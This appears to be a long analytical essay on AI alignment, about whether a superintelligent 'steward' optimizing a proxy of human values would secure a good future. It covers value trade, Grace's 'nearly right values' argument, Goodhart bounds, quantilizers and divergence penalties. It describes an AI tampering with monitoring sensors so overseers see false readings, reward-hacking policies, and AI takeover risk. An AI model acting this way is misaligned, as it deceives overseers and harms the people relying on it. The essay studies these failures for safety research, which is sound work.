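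This comparison makes it less reassuring that realistic optimizers might stay near familiar states. If value is linear, a steward that permanently kept civilization close to its present form would lose more value than one that expanded and made large mistakes, provided the expansion did not produce more bad than good. If value has a low upper limit, staying near familiar states might lose very little. People who care most about preventing suffering might prefer to stay near them in either case, because terrible mistakes could cause less suffering in a small civilization.

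The loss also depends on the choice being permanent. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, so he does not want people to commit to any particular vision of one. He recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best outcome. Such a society might have a very low risk of catastrophe, many competing moral views and careful methods for making major decisions. A steward could keep society fairly familiar while people worked out what they wanted, as long as people could still change course.

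Another participant in the thread asked why anyone should aim at so small a target as eutopia when they will probably miss it. It might be better to improve society from where it is and settle for a very good, stable future. Moorhouse hopes the two approaches will usually lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. But they could conflict. The participant cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the nearest improvement sometimes moves society away from the ideal.

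A more general worry concerns multiplying tiny probabilities by astronomical values. Moorhouse accepts that the plan with the highest expected value may not be the right one, especially if it is a desperate gamble that probably ends badly. MacAskill likewise worries about being led astray by abstract arguments, and does not recommend abandoning common sense. These replies make the view safer to act on, but they do not settle whether a common-sense utopia has only a tiny fraction of the achievable value.

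### Trade between value systems

People who disagree about values might still reach a near-best future if they could trade. In the companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a world where only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, hold the correct moral view and want to act on it. A reader who doubts that any moral view is correct can use the same reasoning to see how much each group could get of what it wants.

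Trade works best when people want different things. Suppose one group wants a common-sense utopia and would be satisfied with the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as much total happiness as possible. If the smaller group takes all the other galaxies, it gets more than 99.99999999 per cent of the available resources. Both groups then have a future almost as good as possible by their own standards.

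Groups that want the same resources can sometimes share them by making something they all value. Suppose hedonists and people who value wisdom each control half of the galaxies. If they can create minds that each group considers 80 per cent as good as its ideal, filling every galaxy with them gives each group 80 per cent of what it wants, instead of the 50 per cent it would get by using only its own half. If the best compromise is only 30 per cent as good by each standard, both groups get more by using their halves separately.

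The authors expect the second result when both groups have linear values and each has a very specific idea of the best use of resources. Similar values can make trade harder. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Carlsmith's rival factions of hedonists might have the same problem.

A group with linear values would therefore depend mainly on the resources it controlled before trading. At present, few people care about what happens in distant galaxies, so those who do might obtain them for little in return. But people rich enough to have everything they needed might start competing for those galaxies, either as collector's items or to build more shrines to themselves.

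Threats could make things worse. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Suppose people carry out threats that use 1 per cent of all resources. This lowers the value of the future by about 2 percentage points if good and bad things count equally, but makes the future worse than extinction if bad things count 100 times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse have not studied threats closely, and they are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

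They conclude that trade would probably produce a mostly great future if value has a low upper limit, the limit applies to goods minus bads, and bads do not count much more than goods. If threats could also be prevented, trade might succeed on most bounded views. Linear views would still be hard to satisfy, because the people who held the right one would probably control too small a share of resources.

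The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that trade matters only if some people, but not all, have correct moral views and those people have significant power. The authors still consider this the most likely route to a mostly great future. Partly because of such arguments, MacAskill raised his estimate of the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of its potential to 5–10 per cent. These figures are personal judgments rather than model results.

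Like a dictator, a steward that controlled everything and acted on a single value function would have no need to bargain, so people whose values it left out could not trade for even a small share of the galaxies. They would have a better chance if the steward's task were to carry out agreements among many groups, but someone would have to decide which groups took part and how much each controlled at the start.

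## The view that nearly right values are good enough

People would have much less to fear from an all-powerful steward if its values were close to theirs. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts defends this possibility in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction. She argues that nobody has shown that small errors in an AI system's values would be fatal, though she still thinks it is reasonable to worry about AI.

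### Grace's case

Grace argues that human values fill a region rather than a single point. Two people would probably still disagree about some values after a great deal of reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, she argues, you should expect a future it controlled to be no worse than one controlled by other humans. You might still lose a lot compared with a future shaped by your own values, but that worry would apply to control by other humans as well as by AI.

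Carlsmith and Grace both compare AI systems with other humans. Carlsmith asks whether other humans are as dangerous as AI, while Grace suggests that an AI system with roughly human values might be no more dangerous than other humans.

She adds that people with bad values often behave acceptably because it is in their interest, so society can tolerate a wider range of values than most people hold. She expects this extra tolerance to shrink as AI systems become more capable. It would help little with a steward that nobody could reward or punish.

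Grace then asks how far an AI system's learned values are likely to be from the values its developers intended, a distance she calls d. A limited number of training examples makes d larger. Training might also produce a system that only pretends to share the developers' values, and d could then be enormous. She thinks d could be very small if developers avoid that problem. People also seem to learn many of their values from examples, so an AI system's errors might be about as large as the differences between people. Developers can reduce these errors with more data.

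Grace's last argument concerns Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value, such as a mind that lacks boredom. Each example removes one value completely, so she argues that they are weak evidence about smaller changes, which are the more likely result of training on large amounts of data. By the same reasoning, she says, human faces are fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. But AI systems trained on photographs don't leave out noses, and almost none of the generated faces on the website This Person Does Not Exist are obviously deformed.

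A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face might leave out the nose. Grace guesses that writing such a list seemed closer to the plan for giving AI its values in 2009, when Yudkowsky published his essay. She thinks an AI system that learned her values as well as AI has learned faces might act on them better than she does.

### When small errors are harmless

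A short proof supports Grace's view for one kind of small error. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept this result in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, although they disagree with most of her essay.

Suppose the proxy U and the true values V differ by at most ε in every state the optimizer could bring about. Let s be the one of these states with the highest U, and b the one with the highest V.

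1. V(s) ≥ U(s) − ε, because the gap at s is at most ε.
2. U(s) ≥ U(b), because no reachable state has a higher U than s.
3. U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the gap at b is at most ε.

Together, these lines give

V(s) ≥ V(b) − 2ε

so maximizing U instead of V costs at most 2ε.

For example, suppose V scores extinction at 0 and the best reachable world at 100, and U is never wrong by more than 1 point. U might score the best world at 99 and a world worth 98.1 at 99.1. The optimizer would then choose the second world and lose 1.9 points. With errors of at most 1 point, the loss can never exceed 2 points. If the best reachable world is also the best feasible future, errors of up to 5 points would still guarantee a near-best future in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense.

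The proof does not depend on selection strength, so the limit is the same whether someone is comparing ten toasters or 10³⁰ societies.

A proxy can underrate terrible worlds by any amount without doing harm, because the loss is never more than the error X at the chosen state minus the error at the best state. Errors are dangerous when they overrate a bad world or underrate the best ones.

However, a small change to a formula can produce a large change in the scores. In the earlier example with 100 goods, a proxy with almost exactly the right weights but the wrong shape hugely overrated a world containing only one good. The 2ε limit guaranteed little in that case because ε was enormous.

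### Why a small average error guarantees nothing

Developers cannot check every reachable state. They can test a proxy on a sample of cases and measure its average error, but a small average error does not limit how large the loss can be.

Suppose a value function U assigns the correct value to 99 per cent of possible worlds, and those values range from 0 to 99. The other 1 per cent have a true value of 0, but U assigns each of them 100. U is off by only 1 point on average, yet the worlds it scores highest are all worthless.

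Someone who picked a world at random would have a 1 per cent chance of getting one of the overrated worlds. If they drew ten worlds and kept the one with the highest U, the chance would be about 10 per cent. With 100 draws it would be 63 per cent, and with 1,000 more than 99.99 per cent. The proxy is equally accurate in each case, but a wider search is more likely to select a world that the proxy overrates.

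AI developers run a search like this when they have a language model write n answers and keep the one that a learned scoring model rates highest. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result that the loss in true quality can grow roughly as ε√n, where ε² is now the scoring model's average squared error. With a typical error of 1 per cent and 10,000 answers, the loss could in the worst case be as large as the whole quality scale. Developers who looked only at the scores would still see steady improvement as n grew, because the chosen answer outscores one further answer from the same model with probability n/(n + 1), which is about 99 per cent for 100 answers.

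This result describes the worst case, and a scoring model whose errors were mild everywhere would do much better. Grace and her critics can therefore agree about all the mathematics while disagreeing about whether an AI system's values would be close to ours in every state it could bring about, or only in familiar ones.

### Mistakes that look good to people

Jenner and Treutlein expect large errors in unfamiliar situations. Their main example is an AI system that tampers with all the sensors people use to monitor the world, so that everything appears fine when it is not. A scoring model trained on human judgments might be right about almost every normal situation and still score this one highly, because people who saw the false readings would approve.

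More data of the same kind would not help, because people would make the same mistake every time. If developers measured d by how often the system disagreed with human judgments, d could fall to zero while the error remained. Jenner and Treutlein conclude that human values can survive small errors everywhere, but not confusing how the world is with how people think it is.

This example partly answers a challenge from Grace, who says she cannot describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. She doubts that an AI system would cause a disaster if it had a slightly different concept of justice, or if it valued satisfaction slightly too much relative to joy. The sensor example is more convincing than the example of a mind without boredom, because ordinary training could plausibly produce the mistake. But the mistake is slight only in the sense that it rarely shows. Nearly all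 humans, despite their different values, would reject the tampering if they understood it.

Grace could reply that an AI system that understood people well would know that they would object. Jenner and Treutlein agree that it might, but answer that the knowledge would not help unless developers could make the system act on it instead of on the proxy.

The example does not refute Grace's claim, which is only that the set of acceptable values is larger than a single point. In a footnote, she allows that an error of any size might be catastrophic in some directions. Her claim is very likely true, but it does not follow that training would produce values inside the set.

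### The most face-like image

The face analogy has a similar weakness. A face generator makes new images that resemble the ones it learned from. Jenner and Treutlein argue that a steward would need to do more, because people would want it to achieve things no human has achieved, which it would have no examples of to imitate. One obvious method is to train a model to score outcomes and then search for the outcome with the highest score. For faces, this would mean searching for the image that a recognition model rates as most face-like. Jenner and Treutlein say that, with the models available in 2022, that image was not a face.

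Since then, diffusion models have become a standard way to generate images. They start from random noise and remove it step by step. Their typical faults are the mild kind that Grace predicted. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) describes a characteristic "airbrushed" look, which it attributes to poor modelling of fine detail.

A diffusion model's most probable images are very different from its typical ones. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a method to steer a diffusion model towards images it assigns unusually high probability density. Depending on how much noise remained when the steering began, they got blank images, cartoon drawings or blurry pictures. The training data contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling never returned such images in practice.

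A biased coin shows how this can happen. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence is very unlikely to occur. Typical sequences have about 60 heads because there are so many such sequences. Likewise, a very simple image can be more probable than any one realistic photograph. Karczewski and colleagues found a 97 per cent correlation, on a set of face photographs, between the model's probability estimates and the amount of information in an image.

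This test shows that a model can produce excellent samples while the outputs it scores highest look nothing like them. It is not quite the test Jenner and Treutlein had in mind, because a probable image need not look very much like a face.

Other evidence favours Grace. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) used a diffusion model to generate images that should strongly activate chosen regions of the human brain. For a region that responds to faces, the images had very high face content. Although the researchers were searching for high scores, the diffusion model kept the images realistic. The search was also fairly gentle, since they generated 500 images for the region and studied the best 100.

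Developers first train language models to predict human text, and often then adjust them to produce answers that a learned reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can fit the data on people's preferences well and still be a poor target for training. The adjusted models sometimes give repetitive, wordy or exaggerated answers that score well but people dislike.

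Newer generators therefore strengthen Grace's claim that AI can learn a complicated human concept without losing an essential part. They do not show what would happen if a steward searched hard for the highest score. Faces are also an unusually easy case, because almost anyone can tell when a generated face is wrong. People are much worse at judging a plan for a whole civilization, so they might reward a bad plan and never correct the mistake.

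### Values that need few resources

Nearly right values might also be good enough if a rich civilization can provide the things people want with a small share of its resources. A value is satiable if some limited amount of resources satisfies it almost completely. Most people want food, health and safety, for example, but have little use for a thousand times as much food as they can eat.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) consider what would happen to such values if AI made the world enormously richer. They imagine an economy so large that 5 per cent of its output could give everyone $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and entertainment. They estimate that this would require world output to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, or about six doublings.

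They also imagine a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and only slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. Once the country is rich enough, she restricts factory farming, because consumers then lose almost nothing that matters to them. A planner who did not care about animals at all would never restrict it. Bostrom and colleagues therefore think that in a very rich world, whether powerful agents are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. They call a guaranteed minimum of generosity "epsilon-magnanimity".

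On this argument, a steward's values would not even have to be close to ours. Suppose it divides its resources between people's needs and a project of its own. If people receive x units, their needs are met to the degree x/(x + 1), so one unit meets half of them. The steward gives this only a thousandth of the weight it gives its project. If y units go to the project, its score is

U = ln(1 + y) + 0.001 × x/(x + 1)

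Because of the logarithm, each extra unit adds less to the project than the one before. The table shows how the steward would maximize U.

| Total resources | Units for people | Share of people's needs met |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 9 | 90% |
| 1 billion | about 1,000 | 99.9% |

In the last row, the steward spends only a millionth of its resources on people. If it gave people a weight of zero, it would spend nothing on them in any row, so Grace's distinction between changing a value's weight and deleting the value is especially important here.

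But the result depends on the steward's project becoming less rewarding as it grows. If every unit spent on the project added 1 to U, the steward would give people nothing however rich it became, because even the first unit given to them would add at most 0.001. A steward that wanted as many paperclips as possible would behave this way, even if it also cared slightly about human welfare. Similarly, the planner in the animal example restricts factory farming only because rich consumers have little left to gain from cheaper meat.

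Bostrom and colleagues also require that nobody directly opposes the value in question. A steward that mildly preferred an Earth without people would not keep them just because feeding them took few resources. Bostrom and colleagues present epsilon-magnanimity as something policymakers should try to secure, not as a prediction about how AI systems will behave.

The steward's own goals might also be satiable. Grace notes that an AI system with easily satisfied goals need not try to control everything. This works best if the goals have a ceiling that the system can reach. A score such as x/(x + 1) approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a strict maximizer with no other goal would keep acquiring resources for smaller and smaller gains.

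### The dispute since 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to *IABIED Book Review*, they still regard human values as a tiny target among all possible goals, and also argue that developers have very poor aim. Evolution gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, and humans later invented sucralose, a sweetener without calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI system to develop similarly strange substitutes for whatever its developers trained it to want.

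This is mainly a reply to Grace's claim that d is small. If the two authors are right, an AI system's values would not be nearly right, so the 2ε limit offers no reassurance.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies too broadly. Human descendants will also change through culture and natural selection, so by the same reasoning they would lose everything of value and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Hanson doubts that joy is as rare among possible minds as the book implies, or that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later. He also thinks people might be able to keep influencing AI systems for a long time by responding to their behavior.

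A commenter answered with a comparison to car engines. Most ways of putting iron together do not make a good engine, and random changes to a working blueprint would ruin it, but a knowledgeable engineer can change the design without ruining it. On this view, human descendants could remain happy because people who value happiness would deliberately pass it on.

The comparison weakens Hanson's objection but does not rule out Grace's argument. Developers who train an AI system on human examples choose those examples and correct the failures they notice, so training is more directed than making random changes to a blueprint. But they do not understand every part of the system, as an engineer might understand every part of a design.

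MacAskill rejects the book's near-certainty as well. In a comment on *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, he calls the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, perhaps between 1 and 40 per cent, and says he has put the existential risk from AI at 1–10 per cent elsewhere. Yet he expects people to get the future badly wrong even if AI systems are aligned.

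## The view that realistic optimizers stay near familiar states

A flaw in how a proxy scores extreme states does harm only if an optimizer reaches those states. Some researchers therefore argue that the danger arises only with an imaginary agent that compares every possible option and picks the one that scores highest. They say that real agents, human or artificial, think of a few options and choose a good one.

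This reply can be a descriptive claim that agents with values do not search for extremes, or a plan to build AI systems that stay close to behavior people already trust.

### Values that guide the search

The AI researcher Alex Turner proposed the descriptive version in 2022. In his view, an agent's values are many learned influences on its decisions, each active in some situations and not in others, rather than a score it tries to maximize. Someone who values candy might reach for it when they see it, and plan a trip to the shop when they are hungry. If one of these habits disappeared, or took more hunger to set off, the person would still value candy. Turner concludes that an agent's values can be imperfect without being useless.

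He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. At first, both versions of the boy behave alike. As the one who cares about her judgments gets cleverer, he finds their flaws. For example, if she has a crush on his gym teacher, she may think too highly of plans that keep him near the gym. Eventually he might discover a string of meaningless scribbles for which his model of her approval gives an absurdly high number. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for those scribbles.

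Turner accepts that nobody completely escapes the optimizer's curse, but he thinks it is usually mild. The curse is a form of regressional Goodhart in which the highest-rated option tends to be overrated. A researcher choosing between three projects might misjudge one because she is in a bad mood, but she does not search for the project that would mislead her most. An agent that can think about its own thinking would avoid such a search, because fooling itself would not get it what it wants.

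The risk therefore depends on which plans an agent thinks of, as well as how many. In an earlier example, the proxy overrated 1 per cent of possible worlds, and the best of 100 random draws had a 63 per cent chance of being one of them. If an agent's habits of thought produced plans leading to those worlds only once in a million, the chance with 100 plans would be 1 in 10,000.

The argument works best against self-deception, but the error X is the gap between the agent's values and ours. A hedonist steward would see filling the universe with hedonium as an excellent new idea, not a mistake, though its designers might say that it had exploited a flaw in its values. Turner agrees that a very capable agent's values matter, and that an agent that cared mainly about paperclips would be deadly, but he denies that values must be flawless.

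An agent can end up somewhere extreme without an exhaustive search. Turner sketches a planner that starts with a plan to do nothing, thinks of five changes at a time, and adopts those that improve the plan until it can find no more. The optimizer in the recommender example also moved by small steps, and it still eliminated diversity and well-being. Humans can reach extremes by reasoning too. People who endorse hedonium followed a principle they already held, without comparing every possible universe.

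Turner also considers the objection that becoming more intelligent means considering more options, which would bring back the optimizer's curse. He answers that an agent able to foresee this would choose not to search in that way. His answer is plausible for errors the agent would recognize, but it does not protect people from an outcome that the agent wants and they do not.

### Choosing from the top of a trusted range

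The other version is a recommendation that does not depend on how minds work. To counter extremal Goodhart, *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing an option with a high proxy score, but not one so high that it leads to conditions drastically different from those in which people learned the proxy.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this advice into an exact procedure in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. An agent that follows the procedure is a quantilizer, and it chooses an action in three steps:

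1. Start from a baseline, which gives the probability of each possible action. For example, the baseline might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by expected proxy score and keep the best ones, until those kept make up a fraction q of the baseline's total probability.
3. Choose at random among the actions kept, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

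If q is 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the baseline. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions in the baseline.

The advantage of this procedure is a limit on harm that requires no knowledge of what the harm is. Let c(a) be any cost that the proxy ignores, such as the damage from a stock market crash caused by an agent told only to make money. The cost can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 1/q and never takes the others, so

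expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost for the baseline

A maximizer has no such limit. If it always takes an action that the baseline would take once in a billion decisions, it can multiply the expected harm by a billion. Taylor shows that no strategy with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer.

Suppose the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing ruin per decision. With q = 1 per cent, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every ruinous action is in the top 1 per cent by proxy score, which could happen if the proxy overrates exactly those actions. If ruin were unrelated to the score, the chance would stay at one in a million.

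The table shows how the limit changes with q. The second column uses the normal model with a correlation of 0.9 and leaves ruin out of the average.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average gain in V over the baseline (SD) | Highest chance of ruin per decision | Highest chance over 1,000 independent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 2.4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
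| 0.1% | 3.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

Keeping the top tenth gains 1.6 SD. Selecting a hundred times more strongly less than doubles that gain but multiplies the possible risk by 100. Someone who thinks the proxy might be badly wrong somewhere therefore has a good reason to stop at modest selection.

The last column assumes that each decision carries a separate risk, but risk can build up much faster when harm comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose ruin happens only if a government cuts its flood defences ten years in a row, and human officials make such a cut in one year out of 100. If the years are independent, the officials have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of causing ruin over ten years. But if the cut always has the highest proxy score, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent makes it every year, so ruin is certain even though each decision stays within the limit. MIRI notes that ordinary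 quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when common actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

MIRI considers another way caution could fail, in which an agent that only wants a good enough outcome builds a maximizer to get it. A quantilizer probably won't do this if handing over its decisions is very unlikely under its baseline. But people already build powerful AI systems and give them important tasks, so it might not be very unlikely under a baseline copied from human behavior.

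### A penalty for departing from the baseline

AI developers more often use a penalty that grows as a system moves away from its starting point. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. When developers adjust a language model to score well with a reward model, they call the original model the base policy and look for a new policy that maximizes

average proxy score − β × KL divergence from the base policy

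where a larger β keeps the new policy closer to the base. For a new distribution P and a baseline Q, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the base policy gives a particular answer half the time and the new policy gives it 90 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. For a quantilizer it is ln(1/q), which is 4.6 when q is 1 per cent.

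The penalty is meant to keep the model where its scores are reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that the penalty alone cannot do this if the error X is heavy-tailed. The penalty on a rare event depends on the event's new probability multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more common it has become. A policy can therefore make an extremely rare event billions of times more common and incur only a small penalty, provided the event remains rare.

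Suppose the base policy's answers exceed a proxy score of t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed and has an average of 1.5. Scores above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ answers. A new policy gives such answers once in 10,000 times and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is about 150 higher, but its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.003. If the new policy instead gives answers that score above a billion once in 10 million times, the gain is again about 150, and the divergence falls to 0.0000045.

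Theorem 1 generalizes this example. For any heavy-tailed distribution, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily close to zero. Theorem 3 extends the result to policies whose actions have predictable results and whose score depends only on the final state. Language models meet these conditions because each step adds a piece of text and the reward depends only on the complete answer.

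For light-tailed quantities, by contrast, a limit on the divergence also limits how far the average can rise, and the rise shrinks to zero as the divergence does (Theorem 2). If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t³, raising the average by 150 would require a divergence of at least 145.

If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies with almost no divergence from the base policy have arbitrarily high proxy scores but no more true value than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization has gained nothing, which is harmless if the base policy was already good, but the theorems do not rule out something worse. If the overrated answers that the new policy gives once in 10,000 times were also ruinous, its true value would fall below the base policy's.

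Theorem 4 gives a reassuring result when error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit. In that case, the best policy's average true value grows without limit as developers reduce β. This happens because the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to the power U/β. Since U = V + X, this factor splits into one part for V and another for X, so when V and X are independent, selecting for X does not interfere with selecting for V. For example, if V follows a normal distribution with an SD of 1, its average rises to 1/β.

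Independence is a strong assumption, because errors are often larger in some kinds of states than in others. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true value, V, is normally distributed and the proxy is exactly right except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error. An optimizer that accepts only very high proxy scores ends up almost entirely with states in that range, because a large error is much more common there than an equally high true value. They give the limit of average true value as 0, but it is 1, since the optimizer still selects for the best states in the range. With either limit, average true value stops rising, whereas it would have risen without limit if the error had been just as large everywhere.

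Training may not find one of these bad policies even when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they think training would more often raise both the score and the divergence. Developers could also rule these policies out by giving the proxy score a maximum, but that can distort the proxy in another way. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to distinguish a large gain or loss from an enormous one.

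### A stricter penalty

A penalty could instead grow quickly whenever a rare outcome becomes more common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = average of (new probability ÷ baseline probability) − 1

with the average taken over what the new policy does. The policy that earned 150 points through answers scoring above a million had a KL divergence of 0.003. Its chi-squared divergence is about 10 billion.

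Suppose the proxy and true value have a correlation of r across the states and actions of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where the gains are relative to the base policy and in SDs of its scores. The guarantee does not assume normal distributions, light tails or independent errors. It needs only the correlation under the base policy and finite SDs, and it allows the proxy to be wildly wrong about states that the base policy seldom reaches.

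A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, so the bound also shows how small q can safely be for a single decision. The table assumes a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores.

| Fraction kept (q) | Gain in U (SD) | Guaranteed gain in V (SD) | Expected gain in V if the normal model holds (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
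| 1% | 2.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 |

The guaranteed gain is highest when the quantilizer keeps about a fifth of the baseline. If it keeps only the top 1 per cent, the normal model predicts a large improvement, but in the worst case true value falls by 1.9 SD. With a correlation of 0.99, keeping only the top 1 per cent would still guarantee a gain of 1.3 SD. A better proxy therefore allows stronger selection, but there is still a limit whenever the correlation is below 1.

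Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of patients with diabetes, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy looked almost the same action by action, yet patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. The flood-defence example works the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty that compares only actions can allow a policy that lowers true value.

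They tested the method on four realistic tasks. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block motorway ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. The table gives the median true reward for each task. Higher is better, and units differ between rows. The chatbot row uses a larger scoring model as the true reward.

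| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

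Optimizing the proxy freely did much worse than the base policy on every task, while optimizing it with the chi-squared penalty did better on every task. These results support the designed version of the reply, but the table reports each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Designers who cannot measure true reward could not choose the strength that way.

Caution can also prevent most of the possible improvement, as it did on the pandemic task. A policy trained on the true reward did far better than the base policy, but training with the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a tenth of that improvement, and the best penalty tested achieved about a fifth. On the traffic and insulin tasks, the chi-squared penalty achieved more than four fifths.

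Even in theory, the guarantee applies only to policies that stay within states and actions the base policy sometimes reaches. A policy that reaches any other state has infinite divergence from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that when improvement is possible only through new states or actions, the bound cannot justify it. They also construct cases where a better policy exists among familiar states but the bound never guarantees a gain. In those cases, a designer who insisted on a guarantee would have to keep the base policy.

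### The baseline for governing a civilization

Doctors' practice can serve as a baseline for treating diabetes, but a steward has no equally obvious baseline. The most natural candidate is what human governments do, which may not be safe enough. Suppose human government has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe each year. A quantilizer that made one choice a year from the top 1 per cent of human policies could have up to 100 times that chance, which is 1 in 10 each year, or 65 per cent over a decade. We don't know the true figure for human government, so we can't say what level of safety this limit guarantees.

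Human officials have also acted with limited power, under pressure from courts, voters and rival countries. A minister's order to close a newspaper may do little harm if a judge can overturn it, but the same order from a steward might be final. An action can therefore be common in the baseline and still lead to a state that no human government has produced.

Designers could instead compare states rather than actions, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. But no government has settled another star system or ruled a population of digital minds, so the baseline would give such states zero probability. A steward limited in this way could not bring them about, however good they might be.

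Limiting a steward to ordinary actions would keep many of its benefits but would not guarantee that the resulting society is good. Scientists use familiar methods to discover things nobody has seen, so such a steward might still cure diseases or invent new industries. Limiting the states it may bring about can provide a guarantee, but only by excluding most of what would make the steward more useful than a human government.

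What remains could still be valuable. A steward that kept to the top 1 per cent of human decisions would handle every question roughly as well as the best of 100 officials, as measured by the proxy. Few countries have been governed that well. Whether this is enough depends partly on how much value the unfamiliar futures would have contained. If value is linear in resources, they could have contained nearly all of it.

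This view also depends on whether a cautious steward could last. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that staying safe without gaining the main benefits of superintelligent AI may not be enough in the long term if people need those benefits to make their path sustainable. For example, a steward confined to ordinary government might be unable to stop someone else from building a less cautious system.

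Taylor proposes a compromise in which the quantilizer has little effect within a restricted domain but can have a large effect elsewhere. A steward could leave elections, families and courts close to how they are now while it searched more freely for new medicines. The steward's designers would first have to list everything worth protecting, as they would with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding omitted goods constant.

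People could also widen the baseline over time. Each generation would review what the steward had done and add the results it approved of to the range of trusted behavior. The steward could then reach very unfamiliar states without taking a large step. Suppose the steward keeps the half of the current baseline with the highest proxy scores each time, which raises the average score by 0.8 SD, and the variety of options stays the same. After ten revisions, the average would be 8 SD above the original baseline, a score the first generation would have seen less than once in a quadrillion decisions. A bound measured from the latest baseline wouldn't limit that total distance. Safety would depend on whether people judged each new society well, and by the later revisions they would be judging it with values they formed under the steward.

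## Whether errors outgrow value as selection strengthens

Selecting for a higher proxy score U can raise true value V, the error X, or both. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa began studying which of these happens in 2023, and their results became part of the 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues. The outcome depends on how quickly very large errors become rare compared with very large values, and on whether the error tends to be larger in some kinds of states than in others.

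### The least unlikely way to reach a high score

Thomas and Kwa treat optimization as selection above a threshold. They draw states at random, keep those where U, the sum of true value V and error X, is at least t, and ask what the average V of the kept states is. They first assume that V and X are independent.

Suppose V and X both follow a standard normal distribution. On a graph with X on one axis and V on the other, states closer to the origin are likelier. States with a score of exactly t lie on a diagonal line, and the likeliest of them is the point closest to the origin, where V = X = t/2. For a score of 6, the combination V = 3 and X = 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as V = 0 and X = 6. A high score therefore usually means a fair amount of both value and error.

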